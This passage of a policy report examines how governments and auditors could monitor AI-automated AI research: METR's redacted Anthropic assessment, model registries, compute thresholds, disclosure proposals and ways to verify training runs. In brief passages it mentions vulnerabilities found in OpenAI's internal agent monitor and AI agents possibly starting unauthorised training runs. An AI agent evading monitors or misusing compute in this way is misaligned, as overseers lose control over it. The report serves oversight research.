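Part of this dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made it worth having, one could also credit AI with the compute's contribution. A regulator still needs to separate the compute's contribution from AI's direct contribution, because a limit on research compute would affect only the first. Records of research compute would help settle the dispute, because Tadepalli had to assume the increase in compute based on the company's incentives.

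Tom Davidson of Forethought, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), thinks new opportunities such as reinforcement learning also contributed to the acceleration by giving researchers more progress for the same effort. He points out that anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra research effort has to accept that each unit of effort yields more than people thought, which also strengthens the feedback loop. He adds that a doubling from more labour counts against the view that experiments are already a tight bottleneck, though they could become one later.

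METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but says some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

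Anthropic's explanation was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, conceded that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's work, but said that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research. This concern is reasonable even apart from Anthropic's profits, because a list of the algorithmic changes that worked best would be valuable to a rival, and publishing it might speed up the race that monitoring is meant to track.

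Readers can't check the conclusion, however, and METR itself says that they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That finding matters more for early warning than the 1.9 figure, but it is also the hardest to check because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

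METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. A second team with the same documents might therefore have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic could let such a team read the unredacted report, under the same promise of secrecy, and publish only whether it agreed. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company, an idea he takes from the journalist Kelsey Piper.

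Anthropic could also narrow the study while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped the check. METR therefore didn't verify the figure the company published in September, which put safety work at about 6%.

### METR's review of the February risk report

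METR had already examined Anthropic's claims about research automation in a more limited way in May 2026, when it reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic had written in February. Anthropic claimed there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In a review like this, the outsider criticises the developer's argument, whereas in an assessment like the one in November the outsider builds the argument.

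METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants, questions that were too coarse, and a framing that METR thought likely to affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no" when summarising the results. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

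From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The tests are better evidence than the lack of reports, because a company that had automated part of its research might well keep quiet about it.

METR wrote a second review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so the criticism seems to have had some effect. But Anthropic's argument also relied on unpublished internal tests and monitoring, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. By November, METR was telling readers which of its conclusions depended on unpublished evidence.

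METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

### How independent the assessor is

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. But AI companies give it access and free tokens, the units they use to measure model usage, and METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work.

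Some critics think METR's ties to AI companies are too close for it to be a check on them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", named METR as an example, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for that role. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

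METR's record partly addresses this concern. METR said publicly that the February report didn't support its own conclusion, and it objected to the redactions in November. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

The points about staff and authority are harder to answer. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, at a company whose research changes from month to month. Anthropic could call off the compute check, whereas a bank can't call off part of its supervisor's inspection. METR also depends on companies for repeat access, and has said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether it gets that access.

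An assessor that finds a problem may not be able to confirm that it has been fixed. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Levels of assurance

Existing standards require much less access than METR got. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), describes several of them. AEF-1, a voluntary checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness, but doesn't require access to a developer's code, development process or staff. ISO/IEC 42001, for which Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates, requires a company to have procedures for managing AI. A company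 could meet both standards without any outsider learning how fast its research was progressing.

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a stricter scheme in 2026. As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, the scheme has four levels, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). From AAL-2 upwards, outside auditors work with a company for months at least. They have deep access to its systems and examine how it governs itself, manages risk and keeps its work secure. They also have the authority to interview staff about how these processes work in practice.

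METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic resemble AAL-2 in length and in the use of interviews. But the scope was narrower, because METR was studying the speed of research rather than how the company is run, and each request needed Anthropic's permission. Assurance levels are useful to a monitor partly because they fix scope and access before the work begins. A company can still refuse a request or drop a check, but it can't then claim the same level.

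### Auditing what people understand

Even deep access of this kind does not show whether the people who approve AI-made work understand it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve the work that Claude "leads" (26% in Anthropic's estimate) without understanding it. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more.

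Their own evidence comes from leading open-source AI projects, whose code and review comments are public. In data up to June 2026, the projects produced more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. People wrote far fewer comments per line on code from accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

This fits the idea that reviewers are overwhelmed, but it doesn't prove that they understand less. If a project produces three times as much code and reviewers write as many comments as before, the comment rate falls by two-thirds even if they read every line. Good code also needs fewer comments. And companies have their own ways of reviewing code, so the open-source figures are weak evidence of how carefully staff at Anthropic or OpenAI check theirs. An experiment that the paper cites is more direct evidence. Programmers who used AI while learning a new software library understood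 it less well than those who didn't and, on average, weren't significantly faster.

Bodkin and colleagues want outside auditors to test how well people at AI companies understand their own work, much as examiners test a doctoral candidate. The auditors pick a contribution, such as a change to a training procedure or an experiment and its conclusions. They study the code and records, then call in the people responsible at short notice, so that nobody has time to relearn the material. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers.

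At least one person must understand each important part of the design, the code and the research process in depth. For results and their analysis, good familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

After a failed audit, the company can't release anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that staff have closed the gap. For a minor gap, the auditors give a conditional pass with a deadline. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold as though it had failed. The restrictions stay in force during an appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

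Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. If a fraction p of all contributions would fail, and the auditors choose n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

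Auditing 17 contributions a quarter would almost certainly expose a company where staff don't understand 25% of the work. But if all 17 passed, up to 16% of the work could still be poorly understood, at 95% confidence. With a true failure rate of 5%, the auditors would miss the problem 42% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose some contributions for signs of risk, such as little evidence of human review, and pick others at random to track the failure rate over time.

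Unlike figures on speed and automation, the failure rate would give a monitor of recursive self-improvement a measure of whether the people still in the process are contributing any judgement. It could rise before the official share of AI-led work does, because a person who no longer follows the work may still be recorded as its supervisor. It could also rise because a team was careless or a key member had left. Bodkin and colleagues suggest allowing two months after such a departure for someone else to learn an important system.

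The auditors need to understand the work too. They may use AI to prepare, but they must be able to run the meeting and defend their grades using their own knowledge. As AI produces more of the research, auditing it this way requires more outside experts who know the company's methods well, but most people who know those methods learned them as employees.

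## Registering developers, models and training runs

METR studied Anthropic because Anthropic invited it in. A register requires an entry from everyone who meets a stated condition, so it doesn't depend on an invitation. Its designers have to decide whether to register developers, models, training runs, data centres or companies' internal research programmes. They also have to decide what triggers the duty to register, what the developer declares, who may read the entries, and what happens to those who don't comply.

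### Lists compiled from outside

Researchers listed AI projects before governments did. In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, published *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. He tried to find every project that aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Using public sources, he found 45 projects in 30 countries. For each, he recorded the type of institution, its size and stated goals, any military connections, whether it published its code, and whether it worked on safety. He and two colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

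Baum didn't need anyone's cooperation, so no company could refuse to take part. But he could record only what projects had made public, which leaves out most of what a monitor of recursive self-improvement would want, such as how much compute a company has or how it uses its unreleased models. The lists also went out of date quickly. Neither includes Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

### Proposals for national registries

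In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments should at least know which large models exist and who is building them. Hadfield and three other researchers set out a fuller design in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Developers would register a model's architecture and size, the compute and data used to train it, and its test results. The government would enforce this mainly by barring other businesses from using unregistered models, with fines as a secondary measure.

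Banning the use of a model is a sensible way to regulate products, since the developer can't earn money from a model that nobody may use. It works much less well for research automation. If a company keeps its best model for its own researchers, there are no customers for a ban to block, so only the fines would affect the company.

In September 2024, scientists from China and Western countries proposed an international body to make sure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration and disclosure. The proposal appeared in a statement from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice. A national register can't cover developers in other countries, but a shared minimum would give each government some idea of what was happening elsewhere.

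### What the existing rules collect

No law in force requires a developer to report how much of its research is done by AI, but some rules cover models that a company uses internally.

| Rule | Trigger | Internal use of models | AI research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty, October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or a very large computing cluster | Yes, from the planning of a training run | No |
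| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Limited | As a possible risk from the model |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Only where the developer treats it as such a risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in revenue | Depends on the developer's framework | No separate duty |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Depends on what auditors examine | No separate duty |
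| China's filing system | A public service that could influence opinion | No | No |

An executive order from President Biden created the closest thing so far to a register of training runs. It required developers to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, even one they were only planning to train. They had to describe how they protected the model and share the results of safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at 40% of its peak, would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so officials would have known about both the cluster and the training run.

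In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version with mandatory reports on frontier models and clusters (Insurance Journal, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. Even the fullest version of the reporting requirement would have given useful early notice of who was about to train a large model, but would not have shown whether people or AI systems had designed the model.

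The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP, or once it knows that the model will. The Commission publishes a list of these models, and it can add a smaller one because of its abilities or number of users. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act mainly covers models placed on the European market and exempts research done before that point, so it may not cover a model that its developer never means to sell.

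In China, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must file it with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment. The assessment deals largely with the content the service produces. The rules exempt organisations that develop and use such AI without offering it to the public. China's list is therefore of little use for tracking research inside AI companies, although it is a good guide to the chatbots on sale there.

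### California's law and its successors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of companies' internal activity than the others. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company reviews a model before releasing it or using it extensively within the company, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office keeps these confidential. Developers must report serious safety incidents within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

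These summaries come close to what a monitor needs, but they cover danger rather than progress. A company could go through a change as large as Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% AI-led research, conclude each time that the risk was low, and file truthful summaries that never mentioned the change.

The law follows the "trust but verify" approach set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies know the most about their models, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and officials get powers to check it. A Carnegie Endowment study, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends the law as a way to gather evidence when acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed. The law's value will depend on choices California is still making, including which companies the rules cover, how detailed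 a framework must be, and how officials sort through incident reports. The study lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges California has yet to meet.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York has opened registration under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Officials can use the register to find which companies to contact, but it doesn't list what those companies are running in their data centres.

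Illinois's SB 315 adds a check on the declarations. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could learn a lot about research automation if a company's framework covers it. But leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI have said research could be fully automated by 2028, so the first audits may come late.

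### How a compute threshold wears away

Most of these rules use compute as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an official can check it against the number of chips. Its weakness is that algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C₀ today will take

C₀ / g^t

after t years. With g at 3, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. The estimates of efficiency growth vary a great deal, so the table also shows Tadepalli's central figure of 2.5 and the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, which is 10.

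| Years later | FLOP needed if it falls 2.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 10^22 |

If training efficiency triples each year, the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 will still cover a capability that only just triggers the 10^26 rule today for about 25 months, or for about one year if efficiency grows tenfold annually.

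There are two reasonable ways to update the threshold, and one lowers it while the other raises it. Suppose that each year efficiency triples and the largest training runs grow fourfold. After two years, a regulator who wants to keep registering models as capable as today's 10^26 model has to lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25. If the regulator wants to register only the frontier, the threshold has to rise to 1.6 × 10^27, which is 144 times as high.

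For recursive self-improvement, the most capable models matter most at first, since they will probably be the first that can do research without people. Once one company has such a model, the lower threshold matters too, because every year more companies could afford to build one like it. A regulator could use both thresholds, requiring light registration above the lower one and detailed reports above the higher one.

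Research automation would also make the compute threshold go out of date faster. In Forethought's example, software improves thirtyfold in a little under a year, so a model that once took 10^26 operations to train could be matched with 3.3 × 10^24. If software improved threefold a year, the same reduction would take more than three years. A regulator who reviewed the threshold every two years would therefore be furthest behind during the acceleration that the register was supposed to reveal.

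Another difficulty is deciding which compute counts towards a threshold. A company might use 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which puts it just under a threshold of 10^26. If it also spent 2 × 10^25 generating training data with an older model, it would exceed the threshold only if the rule counts that step. A threshold for single runs also misses most research. A thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP each use as much compute as one registrable model, but none would have to be registered. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

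### Revenue, spending and capability as triggers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* discusses regulatory triggers based on the developer, the cost of making a model, the model's properties and its effects in the world. H.R. 8094, a bill in the US Congress, would cover companies with more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads or a training run above 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 8094*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover a developer that has started or finished a 10^26 FLOP run and also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

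The choice matters more than it may seem. Consider three invented developers:

- An established seller has $2 billion in revenue, 20 million monthly users, and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
- A private laboratory has no revenue. It spends $800 million a year on training and uses its 2 × 10^26 FLOP model only for its own research.
- An efficient newcomer spends $15 million on training and sells a 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP model, which has a million users.

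| Developer | EU notification | California's fuller duties | H.R. 8094 | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established seller | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Private laboratory | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient newcomer | Yes | No | No | No |

The main concern here is the private laboratory that uses a very large model for AI research. California's revenue test exempts it from the fuller duties, and the European rules probably don't cover it because it sells nothing. Revenue is easy to verify, but it measures commercial success. A spending test is better for this purpose because even a secretive laboratory has to pay for chips.

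Spending thresholds also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given capability falls ninefold in two years, matching a model that cost $100 million to train will cost about $11 million at constant prices. Cheaper chips would lower that further. Because ARI requires a developer to meet both the compute and spending thresholds, lowering the compute threshold alone would not cover a newcomer that spends too little to meet the other.

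ARI acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy. It wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually switch to a definition based on capability, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing frontier models. Capability is the right trigger in principle, because a register could then list every model able to do a given kind of research, however much compute was used to train it. But nobody knows a model's capabilities until they have trained and tested it, and models are already nearing the maximum score on the best public tests of research ability. Developers would also need a reason to run the tests. The regulator could require testing above a low compute threshold, then use the results to decide which developers have to report in detail.

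### Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal

In October 2026 ARI proposed that major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). Its August blueprint had described how such disclosure could work, borrowing from the reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. The disclosures would amount to a register of internal research programmes and fill the gap that the other rules leave.

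Under ARI's proposal, each covered developer would file a confidential report every quarter. Between reports, it would have four business days to tell the government about any material change in how much of its research was done by AI, whether or not a risk had appeared. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) had recommended a narrower duty for developers to rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks arising from AI-accelerated research.

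The main entry would be the share of compute going to autonomous AI work in each of several broad categories of research. Congress would set the categories, and the regulator would write the detailed measurement rules. ARI prefers compute because auditors can check it against machine records. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI had done, but only as a supplement.

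Uniform rules are important because small choices can change the numbers a lot. 吕 reported that Anthropic's 6% figure for safety work rises to about 12% if the company counts only the research that AI was driving. Both figures are legitimate, and a company free to choose could publish whichever looked better.

The reports would also cover human oversight. Developers would have to show that people can and do step in before AI output enters the wider research, and that they have enough time and information to check the volume of work properly. As evidence, developers would report the share of outputs that a person examined. If agents produce 20,000 pieces of work in a quarter and staff examine 1,000, the share is 5%. If the agents then triple their output and staff still examine 1,000, the share falls to 1.7%, which would be an early sign that people were losing track of the work.

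Much can change between quarterly reports. Anthropic's AI-led share, for example, grew by an average of about 12 percentage points a quarter between February and August. The four-day filings are meant to cover such gaps, but whether they do depends largely on how the regulator defines "material". If the definition required a jump of, say, 15 points within a month, Anthropic might never have had to file one. A threshold based on the total change since the last quarterly report would catch steady growth better.

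"Autonomous" also needs a careful definition. Otherwise, a company could reclassify much of its agents' work as supervised by having someone click "approve" once an hour. ARI's oversight measures would make this harder, because the same filing would show how little of the work that person had examined.

A developer would have to keep the data underlying its filings, and the regulator could send its own examiners or accredited private ones to inspect it. Knowingly false statements would bring penalties, while a company that corrected an honest mistake would be protected. No developer would face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone". This gives developers a sensible but incomplete incentive to disclose, because the findings could still lead to closer examination or stricter reporting.

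### The federal task force

ARI's October proposal came as a new federal task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). On 4 October, President Trump had appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the task force. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group, which Trump calls the "Super Intelligence Force", reports to him and his chief of staff.

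Its job includes carrying out a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed on 29 September. The companies promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of frontier development. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety standards and procedures for incidents. The task force would offer guidance and consider whether the government needed stronger powers.

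As a former chairman of the SEC, Clayton knows the kind of filing ARI has in mind. He also oversaw the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves. Nguyen thinks companies left to themselves would probably measure dangerous capabilities, control, and whether AI can develop itself automatically. Self-regulation might therefore produce some data on research automation, but the companies would choose the measurements and judge the results.

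Mandatory filings would take an act of Congress, which looks distant. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The task force could still ask the six companies to file voluntarily in a common format. That would give the government some practice at reading such reports, though a company could stop filing whenever its numbers became awkward.

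### Cost, secrecy and entrenchment

Registering would cost little for the companies that matter most. Suppose compliance takes ten people and $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but it equals 5% of the training budget of one that spends $100 million on training. A company near the threshold might therefore train a slightly smaller model to avoid the paperwork.

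Incumbents could gain a more serious advantage from registration if they help to write the rules. Nguyen warns that nobody will trust the six companies if they alone define safety, and he wants the self-regulatory body to admit AI users, government laboratories and public-interest groups. ARI would let developers advise on standards but have the regulator write them. A duty to report is also much milder than a licence, since a newcomer doesn't have to wait for permission. It would become more like a licence if the government barred customers from using unregistered models, as the 2024 registry proposal would.

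Leaks are a harder problem. A government office that held every developer's research figures would be an obvious target for spies. ARI proposes exempting the filings from freedom-of-information requests and securing them to match their sensitivity. The office could also avoid collecting the most valuable secrets, such as which algorithmic changes worked.

If companies filed evidence confidentially instead of publishing it, a regulator could read the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment without competitors seeing it. The public would have to trust the regulator, but the regulator could compare companies, which METR could not do from inside one company.

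Other proposals divide information in a similar way. H.R. 8094 would have the FTC decide what developers must give the regulator and what they must give the public, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). ARI would have the government publish aggregate reports on research automation, with public summaries from individual companies only on safety, evaluation and oversight.

Aggregation protects secrets poorly when there are only a few companies. If the government published a simple average of 30% for the AI-led share of research at four developers, a developer whose own share was 18% could work out that the other three averaged 34%. If only two companies had filed, it would know its rival's exact figure, 42%. The government could publish ranges instead, or wait six months, but either would make the report less useful as a public warning, though officials who could see the original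 filings would lose no information.

### The risk of false assurance

A full register could make a government feel better informed than it is. ARI made a version of this argument against using California's law as the national standard in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), quoting the California report's warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient". ARI proposes combining disclosure with minimum safety standards and government examiners.

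Examiners can confirm that a number is correct, but interpreting it is harder. The agents' share of compute, for example, can rise because a company has shut down an unrelated service, as may have happened at OpenAI in July. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a similar difficulty with OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, under which CAISI would measure recursive self-improvement. The institute argues that the obligations listed in the blueprint have to be met in sequence and have prerequisites it doesn't state. For instance, reports can be comparable only if people first agree on the measurements.

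Governments also need people who can interpret the filings. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. That amount is below the $100 million threshold at which ARI's blueprint would cover a developer.

A register would still be worth having despite these problems, although it should not be treated as proof of safety. Even imperfect quarterly figures from every large developer would show whether Anthropic's 26% was typical, which nobody outside the companies can find out now. Collecting the figures while people still do much of the work would also create a record that would be hard to reconstruct later.

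Some entries will be missing even if every company is honest, because a company can't register a training run that it doesn't know about. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* urges developers to watch for AI agents that misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

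## Checking declarations and finding undeclared projects

An inspector tests whether a developer's declaration is true by comparing its claims, such as the size of a training run, with records and machines. Testing whether the declaration is complete can require searching buildings that nobody has mentioned.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four checks:

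- The developer really did the declared work, in the way it described.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large jobs.
- Nobody has a large undeclared data centre, or a similar number of chips spread over many places.

A developer with something to hide will target the check that is easiest to evade. If three of the checks would each catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth only 20% of the time, a careful violator faces about a 20% risk of being caught.

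### How much there is to find

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Chips rarely reach their top speed in practice, so assume 40% utilisation. The run then takes

10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 41 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. The chips would cost about $900 million at the 2025 price that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give for H100s. Their paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter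 than people.

Research can need far less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of those innovations took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 experiments of that size in the same 100 days.

| | One run of 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 experiments of 10^21 FLOP |
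|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips needed for 100 days | 29,000 | 290 |
| Power | 41 megawatts | 0.4 megawatts |
| Cost of the chips | $900 million | $9 million |
| Chips that have to work together | Tens of thousands | 8 |

The experiments need 1% of the compute and don't have to run in the same building. Eight chips finish one experiment in less than four days and draw 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

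However, the other half of the innovations took more compute, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. Researchers who want to improve the best models have to test their ideas at larger scale, and larger experiments are easier to detect.

Compute monitoring is weakest in the scenario where a warning matters most. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips is more likely if AI researchers can make do with small experiments, and compute monitoring misses small experiments.

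### Chip registries and cloud customers

Chips are easiest to count where they are made. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The paper proposes an international directory of chip owners. Monitors would count the chips at the factory, follow them through packaging and sale, and record who owns each one. Owners would report resales and losses, and inspectors would visit a random sample of the chips to confirm they were still there. Customs records and large payments to chipmakers would provide a rough independent check.

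A directory shows how many chips exist and who should have them, but not what they are being used for. It would also be incomplete at first, because companies bought many chips before anyone was keeping track. The MIRI draft would have intelligence and law enforcement agencies locate these older chips. It argues that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. For example, if the world has 10 million chips and the directory covers 99% of them, the missing 100,000 are enough for three secret runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. The 1,000 small experiments would need only 0.003% of the world's chips.

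Developers can also rent chips, so governments could require cloud companies to identify and report customers who rent large amounts of compute. The reports would show who used how many chips and when, but a customer with 290 chips would be hard to notice, and a large developer with its own data centres would have no outside supplier to report it. Reporting duties would also help to assign blame. Baker and colleagues point out that a cloud company should notice a violation on its own machines before an international inspector does, so a failure to report it could suggest that the company was involved.

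### Power use and satellite images

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. Several work without the suspected country's permission. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and construction work, and infrared cameras can pick up the heat from chips. Electricity data can reveal large, unexplained power use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already uses satellite images to plan its inspections.

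A 41-megawatt site is hard to hide completely, though its owner could disguise it as another kind of facility or spread the work over smaller sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Images are still useful because hiding a data centre from satellites adds to its cost and usually involves more people, any of whom might reveal it.

Power use sets an upper limit on computation. In 100 days, the 41-megawatt site could perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations, with every chip at full speed. The limit depends on the type of chip, since newer ones do more work per watt. An inspector who knew only the power reading couldn't tell whether the site had trained one large model, served customers or run thousands of experiments. The small research programme would use 0.4 megawatts, too little to attract attention in most cities.

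### Training records that an inspector can re-run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to check what the owner says about them. Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original. Shavit proposes a way to check it by repeating only small parts:

1. At random times, low-level software on each chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It records a hash, a short code that would change if the weights were different.
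2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, with the data in order, the settings and regular copies of the full set of weights, called checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes. The developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each one.
4. The inspectors choose a few stretches of training between checkpoints, re-run them, and see whether they arrive at the weights the developer declared.

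Small hardware differences mean that even an honest re-run won't match perfectly. The inspectors accept a stretch if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the declared checkpoint, W′ is the result of the re-run, and ε is the tolerance.

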